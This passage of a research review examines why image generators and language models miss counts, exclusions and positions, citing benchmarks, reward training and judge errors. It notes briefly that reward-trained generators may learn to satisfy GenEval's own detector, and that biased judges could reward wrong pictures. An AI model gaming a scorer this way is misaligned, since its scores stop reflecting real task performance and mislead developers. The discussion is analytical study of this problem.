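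Some methods change the encoder's output instead. *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) repeatedly adjusts the text vectors using an estimate of how many objects the picture contains. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) reports that Imagen drew the right number 1.5 to 2 times as often with an encoder trained to count. These gains suggest that a better text vector can help, even though the encoder isn't the main obstacle for large numbers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *CountDiffusion* (2025) corrects the count during generation without changing the generator's weights.

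### Rewarding correct pictures

Ordinary training rewards a denoiser for predicting noise, and a miscount may cost it almost nothing. Reward training scores the finished picture instead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each prompt, the generator draws a group of pictures, and object detectors count what is in them. On counting prompts, the reward is

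$$r = 1 - \frac{|n_{\text{drawn}} - n_{\text{requested}}|}{n_{\text{requested}}}.$$

The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the generator draws 4, 3, 6 and 4. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 1, which become about +0.9, −0.3, −1.5 and +0.9. Training makes the steps that led to the two correct pictures more likely and the steps that led to the other two less likely.

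This requires trial and error, but a flow-matching generator always produces the same picture from the same starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore add a little fresh noise at every step, with a correction that preserves the overall distribution of pictures. To save time, they use 10 steps during training and the usual 40 for testing.

The improvement on GenEval, which requests at most four objects, was very large:

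| GenEval category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Colours on the right objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, and the reward used GenEval's scoring software. The scores therefore measure how well the generator learned this test, and other tests are better evidence of what else it learned.

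Some of the improvement carried over to objects and numbers outside the training data. In a separate run, the researchers trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, and the counting score rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the position score from 0.26 to 0.84. When they trained only on requests for two, three or four objects and tested on requests for five or six, accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, but more than half the pictures were still wrong.

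Yue and Vance tested reward-trained generators and found large improvements for two to four objects but almost none for ten to thirty. A generator that had learned a general counting procedure should have improved more on the larger counts. These generators seem more likely to have learned what two, three and four objects look like, with some benefit for neighbouring numbers.

Different wording also reduced the benefit. On T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ substantially from the training prompts, the score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, but the score for numbers rose only from 0.593 to 0.675. Non-spatial relations barely changed, from 0.315 to 0.320, though that measure may be insensitive, because all four generators scored on it fell between 0.313 and 0.320. These results don't show whether reward training fixes failures on "a mouse chasing a cat"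 or on exclusions, which GenEval's six categories don't cover.

Training a generator on a detector's scores can worsen aspects of its images that the detector doesn't measure. The generator reached 0.95 on GenEval with or without a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but one automatic quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When the researchers rewarded human preference instead and left out the penalty, different seeds produced nearly identical pictures.

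Later methods have slightly higher GenEval scores. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) reports 0.96 both overall and on counting. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reaches 0.93 with a different kind of generator, which works with discrete image tokens. *PromptRL* (2026) trains a language model to rewrite prompts while it trains the image generator, and reports 0.97 overall and 0.99 on both counting and position when it uses the rewriter. These small differences mean little, because the three papers that list a score for Flow-GRPO itself put it at 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95, a spread as wide as most of the reported gains.

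Reward training is still the best evidence that a standard generator can learn small counts and simple positions without a new encoder or new captioned photographs. The method trains the denoiser on its own pictures, so the text vectors must already have contained enough information about number and position. The denoiser's original training had not taught it to use that information, which supports the view that number and position words have little effect because they seldom help to predict the noise. A few thousand steps of reward training on small groups of objects is a poor test of whether denoisers could learn larger numbers, since no picture in that training had to contain, for example, twenty-five cups.

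### Systems that plan and check their own pictures

OpenAI's current products add a language model that can reason before it draws. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026), the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 can plan a layout and check its work before showing the result. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reports that it can also produce several images from one request.

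These are descriptions of the product, and OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for it contains no scores for counts, exclusions or relations. It compares the two modes on prompts designed to produce forbidden content. Before filtering, a grader found violations in 22.0% of pictures from the ordinary mode and 6.7% from the thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking mode to turn such requests into safe ones. The reasoning stage can therefore change what appears in a picture, but here it departs from the prompt to do so.

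OpenAI says that Images 2.5 understands complex visual instructions better and is more likely to keep the requested composition and details, but it again gives no figures for the three kinds of instruction. The same release introduced Sketch, which lets a user draw a rough layout for the model to follow. Like the pasted grid, the sketch supplies positions directly, so the generator doesn't have to infer them from words.

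The prompts in OpenAI's demonstrations also tend to specify the layout. *ChatGPT صور* (2025), the Arabic launch page for GPT-Image-1.5, compares an old and a new model on a grid of six rows and six columns, with a different named item in each cell. The prompt is demanding, but it gives each of the 36 items its own place. Asking for 36 identical cups would test something else, because the generator would have to work out the layout from the number.

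There is little independent evidence, and most of it can't isolate the effect of planning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* tested a complicated prompt that began with a monkey holding a pink banana and sitting on a tiger. Both modes handled it well, so this single trial shows no advantage for thinking. The larger tests in earlier sections found impressive results on clocks but many failures when a prompt described positions from an object's point of view. In *GenOlympiad*, having a separate language model rewrite the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall pass rate, so whatever planning the model did itself left much to improve.

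Google's position is similar. Its documentation describes a thinking process for Nano Banana Pro, and Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* reports that Google says Nano Banana 2 matches Nano Banana Pro's image quality. Image quality is separate from following a count, and Nano Banana Pro got none of the nine clock pictures right when Cazzaniga gave the times in digits.

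Checking can help only if the checker is good enough. Suppose that a generator draws twenty cups correctly 21% of the time, and that the system keeps drawing until its checker accepts a picture. A perfect checker would eventually deliver the right number every time. If the checker accepts 90% of correct pictures and 30% of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted picture is correct is

$$\frac{0.21\times 0.90}{0.21\times 0.90 + 0.79\times 0.30} \approx 0.44.$$

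More attempts won't raise this figure, because the system stops at the first picture that passes. Vision-language models miscount crowded scenes and give inconsistent answers about negations, so they are likely to accept some of the mistakes that generators make.

A system also has to be able to correct the errors it finds. In Keleher's spider test, Nano Banana detected the unwanted leg but failed to remove it. Guo and Du tested a simple version of this approach on NegGenBench by generating a picture with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, then telling an editing model to remove the excluded part. This succeeded in 48.8% of cases, compared with 19.5% for pictures generated without a negative prompt, but 12.5% of the edited pictures no longer showed the main object. Removing wheels from an existing bicycle is evidently easier than drawing one without them, which suggests that some of the original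 failures came from defaults rather than an inability to draw the result.

A simple experiment is missing for commercial systems. Researchers would run the same prompts with thinking off and on, have people score counts, exclusions and relations separately, and record the rewritten prompt and the number of attempts.

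## What the failures show about following specifications

A specification is a set of requirements, and a picture that misses any one of them fails. The prompt "seven cups on a desk without a lamp" has five requirements: there are cups, there are seven of them, there is a desk, the cups are on it, and there is no lamp.

If a generator meets requirement $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its failures are independent of one another, the chance that it meets all $n$ requirements is

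$$P(\text{all}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

If a generator meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole prompt right about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). To get the whole prompt right 90% of the time, it would need to meet each requirement about 99% of the time, which means making roughly a tenth as many errors.

The share of pictures that are completely right depends heavily on whether failures are independent. It would be 90% if every failure fell in the same tenth of the pictures, and zero if each picture failed on exactly one of the ten requirements. Real generators fall somewhere in between. Some failures occur together because, for example, a picture that leaves out the cat also fails on the cat's colour.

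### The old test stopped working

GenEval, the automated test from 2023, shows how scores for simple requirements can mislead. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures made from GenEval's 553 prompts and compared them with the automatic scores.

| Generator | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
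| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The automatic scores were about right for the older generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini, an error several times larger than the two- or three-point gains papers had been reporting on the test. When a language model expanded the prompts first, Gemini's score from human raters rose to 96.7%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

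GenEval's object detector was mostly at fault. It was trained on COCO photographs, where toothbrushes appear in bathrooms or in people's hands. When a newer generator correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Like the generators, the detector was biased towards scenes common in its training data, so it penalised generators for drawing the unusual scene in the prompt.

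Flow-GRPO's reward training used the same detector as GenEval, so part of its large gain on that benchmark may come from learning to draw objects in a way the detector recognizes.

### Most requirements met, most prompts failed

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, with 100 at each length from three to ten requirements. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven requirements: two objects, two attributes, two counts and a position. The counts go up to seven, and the relations include actions such as chasing. None of the prompts includes an instruction to leave something out.

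People checked each requirement separately in half of the benchmark. The best result came from Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, which met 85.3% of the requirements but got only 35.8% of whole prompts right. These are the scores for individual requirements when the generators received the original prompts:

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
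| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 55.6% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Bagel, with reasoning | 92.9% | 75.9% | 55.6% | 50.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% | 60.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 86.7% |

The two best generators almost always draw the right kinds of object. Most of their failures are in counts and positions. Multiplying Gemini's scores for the bicycles and cows gives about 28%, or 57% without the two counts.

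### Do requirements interfere with one another?

Vatsa and colleagues argue that combined requirements fail even more often than multiplication predicts. They measure this with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{all requirements met})}{p_{\text{count}}\times p_{\text{spatial}}\times p_{\text{negation}}},$$

which is 1 if the failures are independent and below 1 if the requirements interfere. They give an example in which a generator manages each of the three 70% of the time. Multiplication predicts 34.3%, but with a ratio of about 0.58 the generator would get only 20% of the prompts right. These numbers illustrate the idea and don't come from an experiment.

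The results from GenEval 2 allow a rough test. Each prediction below is the generator's average score per requirement (84.4% for Gemini and 82.0% for Qwen-Image) raised to the power of the number of requirements.

| Requirements | Gemini, predicted | Gemini, actual | Qwen-Image, predicted | Qwen-Image, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 55% | 58% |
| 4 | 51% | 58% | 45% | 46% |
| 5 | 43% | 42% | 37% | 40% |
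| 6 | 36% | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| 7 | 31% | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| 8 | 26% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 22% | 12% | 17% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 14% | 2% |

Multiplying the success rates for individual requirements predicts results well for prompts with up to six requirements. With seven to ten, both generators get only about half as many prompts right as predicted. Each actual figure seems to rest on about 50 pictures, so single rows are unreliable, but chance probably doesn't explain such a large shortfall across four rows and two generators. The mix of requirements doesn't explain it either, because multiplying Gemini's separate scores for objects, counts and so on still predicts about 22% success for a typical ten-part prompt.

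An older benchmark, ConceptMix, had similar results. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports that the success rate fell from 83% with one concept to 8% with seven. If each of the seven concepts independently had an 83% chance of success, all seven would succeed together 27% of the time. This comparison is weaker, though, because the added concepts may have been harder than the first.

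"Interference" could mean two things here. Each requirement might become harder to meet when the prompt contains many others, perhaps because the picture is crowded. Or particular requirements might conflict, so that getting the count right makes errors in position more likely. GenEval 2's published results don't show how accuracy on each requirement changes with prompt length, so they can't distinguish between the two.

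Vasileva gave 15 language models writing tasks with one to twelve rules, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" or "no digits", and used a program to check every rule. On average, the models followed a rule 71% of the time when it was the only one and 41% of the time when there were eight. They followed all eight in 5.7% of tasks. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, first failed to follow every rule in at least half of its tasks when there were seven rules. For 12 of the 15 models, this happened at three rules or fewer.

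Within each model, failures on different rules were almost uncorrelated (the average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relation). Only one of 601 pairs of rules had a negative correlation, which a conflict between two rules would produce. The stronger correlations came from shared features of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number.

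The 41% average per rule can't be multiplied across eight rules to estimate how often models follow all of them, because it mixes strong and weak models. The calculation gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva found. If one model follows every rule and another follows none, the average is 50% per rule, but half of the tasks are still completed perfectly.

For text, adding rules makes each rule harder to follow, but there is little evidence that particular rules conflict. The same may be true of image generators. Vatsa and colleagues are probably right that generators do worse on long prompts than multiplying the success rates for each instruction would predict. But their claim that negation, counting and position disrupt one another in particular ways remains untested. GenEval 2 can't test it because its prompts contain no negations.

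### Partial credit on long prompts

A generator can score high on long prompts and still produce very few correct pictures. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* tested 38 generators on its benchmark, *T2I-CoReBench*, which has 1,080 prompts and a checklist of about 12 questions for each. A generator's score is the average share of questions that its pictures pass.

On prompts that state everything explicitly, average scores range from 25.0 for PixArt-α to 89.7 for Nano Banana Pro. FLUX.2-dev, the best open generator, scores 84.7, more than twice Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's 41.5. But if failures were independent, Nano Banana Pro's score of 83.4 on prompts with many relations would mean that it gets a prompt with 15 relations completely right only about 7% of the time.

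Other prompts require the generator to infer part of the picture, such as what happens to a ripe tomato when someone squeezes it. Nano Banana Pro scores 82.7 on these, while Qwen-Image-2512 scores 51.7, down from 83.7 on explicit prompts. When OpenAI's o3 model inferred the consequences first and wrote them into the prompt, the original Qwen-Image's score rose from 49.3 to 72.7. Much of its difficulty was therefore in working out what to draw.

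Reasoning can also make a generator miss requirements. With its built-in reasoning turned on, Bagel improved from 34.1 to 41.9 on the implicit prompts but fell from 46.4 to 39.6 on the explicit ones, perhaps because the rewritten prompts omitted some of the original details. Even when a rewritten prompt states a requirement, the generator may not follow it. In one example, the rewritten prompt explicitly required a car with square wheels, but the generator drew round ones.

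### When the judge has the same weakness

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the generator can score incorrect images above correct ones, whereas random mistakes add noise to the score.

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures of "a desk without a lamp", and 60 of them contain a lamp. A judge that makes random errors on 10% of pictures will pass 36 of the 40 correct ones and 6 of the 60 wrong ones, for a score of 42%, close to the true figure of 40%. A judge that ignores the word "without" and checks for a desk and a lamp will pass only the 60 wrong pictures, for a score of 60%. If a better generator leaves the lamp out of 70 of its 100 pictures, the second judge will give it a score of 30%.

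Real judges are less extreme, but they lose accuracy when a question contains a negation. Using such a judge to select training images or provide a reward could teach a generator to keep drawing the lamp. It would also make the problem hard to notice, because the scores would improve.

The weakness extends beyond negation. Vasileva points out that language-model judges also have trouble with many simultaneous requirements, which is where the models they judge fail most. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as its main judge, and the correct answer to every question on its checklists is "yes", so a judge that tends to answer "yes" would raise every generator's score.

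Automatic judges can also be too strict. On the actions in GenEval 2, such as chasing and jumping over, people gave four recent generators an average score of 65.0%, while the automatic judge gave them 31.4%. A developer who trusted the automatic score would conclude that actions were by far the generators' worst skill, but people scored the generators slightly higher on actions than on counts.

Vision-language models judge pictures more accurately when asked about one requirement at a time. With the same model as the judge, GenEval 2's method of asking separate questions ranked a correct picture above a wrong one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt. Single-question judges also became less reliable on pictures from generators newer than the judge, and separate questions reduced this problem. Positively worded questions also help when checking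 exclusions.

### From pictures to models in general

Some people see a broader warning in these failures. They argue that the model encoded a clear instruction but followed a learned default anyway, so the same could happen with other instructions in other models.

The first step is mostly sound. In the study of the original GenEval, three people judged each picture, and all three agreed on 85.1% of the pictures. Some of the disagreements probably came from odd pictures rather than unclear prompts.

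The second and third steps hold for some instructions, such as the time on a clock, but not for all. For example, researchers don't yet know whether the newest text encoders indicate which object to leave out. A learned default also can't explain why a model adds an elephant when asked for a room without one, since it wouldn't otherwise put an elephant there.

Extending this conclusion to other kinds of model requires evidence from those models. Most image generators learned from captions, which rarely describe what an image leaves out. Chatbots receive extensive further training on following instructions, so they might not have the same problem.

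### Language models that ignore "not"

Older language models also had trouble with negation and with instructions that went against familiar text. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One winning entry told models to end a famous saying with a different word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Another entry used negated questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes research from 2023 in which larger models were no better at negation, or were worse, and only training on instructions reduced the problem.

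In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models pairs of sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%.

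"Not" nevertheless moved the models' preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs. Suppose a model gives "frog" 50 times the probability of "dog" in the positive sentence but only twice the probability in the negated one. "Not" has had a large effect, but "frog" is still more likely.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promoted words that commonly go with "amphibian" whether or not the sentence contained "not". When they blocked that attention, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. This is the clearest case of a model that encodes a negation and then loses it to a learned association. The evidence is limited because the researchers report the best result from trying every layer, about a third of the answers were still wrong, and the task was to complete sentences rather than follow instructions.

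Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested instructions directly. He asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, the question might ask for the capital of France and forbid "Paris". If $P_0$ is the probability of the word without the ban, the chance that the model uses it anyway is roughly

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}.$$

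This rises from about 5% for a word the model was unlikely to use to about 45% for one it was almost certain to use. So the strength of the default matters, as the argument predicts, although individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

When the default was strong, successful bans lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.90 on average, while failed bans lowered it by only 0.19. In 27% of all failures, the ban made the forbidden word more likely, which resembles the elephant problem. But this also happened in 13% of successes, and most failures came from bans that had too little effect.

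### Language models that do as they are told

Other tests are much more encouraging. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), language models played Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, avoided the forbidden words 34.0% of the time when it wasn't given the list and 98.5% of the time when it was.

Taboo leaves more freedom than Rana's questions do. There are many ways to describe a beach without saying "sand", but few good one-word answers to a question about the capital of France when "Paris" is off limits. Similarly, image generators have few good ways to depict a bicycle without wheels.

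Larger models also follow simple bans well. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time and commas every time, but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. In Vasileva's experiment, the ban on a particular word was one of the rules for which compliance fell least as others were added.

Image generators show the opposite pattern from text models. The best open ones usually get small counts right but often draw an excluded object. If one general weakness caused both failures, text and image models should struggle with the same instructions. The differences suggest that the training data and the form of the output matter more. A chatbot can leave out a word by choosing another, and its training data includes many examples of instructions that forbid something.

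The wording of a ban still affects how models respond. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared direct negation with instructions to avoid or exclude something, and compliance differed even though the target and the checking program stayed the same. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open models endorsed questionable actions at a rate of 0.29 when a statement recommended the action and 0.80 when the statement included "should NOT". Commercial models changed much less. But the study counted disagreement with "They should NOT rob the store" as support for robbery, and a model that answers "no" may mean that they should not rob it. This ambiguity could explain part of the result.

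Long lists of rules are a better-established problem. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five language models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. By 80 rules, almost none of the essays followed them all. If failures were independent, a model that followed each rule 99% of the time would follow all 80 only about 45% of the time.

Vasileva found that telling models to plan first made no consistent difference, and that letting them correct their work or make five attempts helped them handle only one or two more rules. Five independent attempts could have raised success by more than 50 percentage points, but the actual gain was 22 to 24 points because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again.

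The final step of the argument therefore holds only partly. Language models can encode an instruction and still follow a default, especially when the default is strong and the instruction leaves few alternatives. Image generators' failures are weak evidence of how often this happens in a chatbot, and testing the chatbot directly gives much better evidence.

### Alexander's bet and Marcus's reply

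The public debate about what these failures mean has centred on a bet. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter named Vitor $100 that image generators would handle five complicated prompts by June 2025. One was "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". Vitor thought success would require a real internal model of the world, while Alexander expected larger versions of existing systems to manage it.

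Alexander would win his bet if a generator, allowed ten pictures for each of five prompts, made at least one completely correct picture for three of them. He declared victory after three months in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but evaluators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, judged that the pictures met only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they judged that DALL·E 3 met two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, ChatGPT's token-by-token generator got all five right in June 2025, and the bet's judge, the writer Gwern, agreed.

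The rules were so lenient that a generator that drew each prompt correctly in only one picture out of ten would have had about a 77% chance of winning. ChatGPT did much better than the rules required, drawing every prompt correctly on its first attempt.

Alexander takes this as evidence that there is no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, models learn deeper and deeper patterns, and people call the result understanding once the patterns are as deep as their own. Larger tests support his claim of rapid progress. Scores from human raters on the original GenEval rose from 42.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, to more than 90% for the generators of 2025. Some of the critics' examples also no longer cause failures. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), ChatGPT correctly drew a violin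 without a bridge, after failing three times in November 2024.

The five prompts, however, tested only whether the right object had the right feature or position. None of them excluded anything or specified more than one of the same object.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won but denies that image generators have mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He points out that the prompts had been public for three years, so they or similar examples could have entered the training data. He also quickly found new failures. One prompt described a row of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. ChatGPT got it wrong four times in a row, then misread its own pictures when he asked it to find the mistakes.

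Failures on this prompt are weak evidence that a generator can't combine parts. The prompt contains at least twelve requirements, and a generator that met each of them 90% of the time would get the whole picture right about 28% of the time. It would fail four times in a row about 27% of the time. Several of the requirements also conflict with strong defaults, such as the number of legs on a dog. The same applies to a prompt for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven on its shoulder, which Alexander admits ChatGPT still got wrong. He compares the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

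Marcus has continued to find errors in newer systems. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, he shows a drawing of a bicycle in which the label for the rear brake points to a gear. He concedes that an average person couldn't complete a similar task either, so the task tests knowledge of bicycles as much as the ability to follow instructions.

Experiments that change one thing at a time give his position better support. A generator that understood how the parts of a sentence combine should do about as well when the two roles are swapped, when "the" is added before a noun, or when the same layout is described from another point of view. The generators tested often did much worse, although only the point-of-view tests included the best current systems.

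Marcus predicted in July 2025 that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and with a year to go, they still are. Even GPT-Image-2 usually fails when a prompt describes two positions in turn, each from the point of view of an object in the scene.
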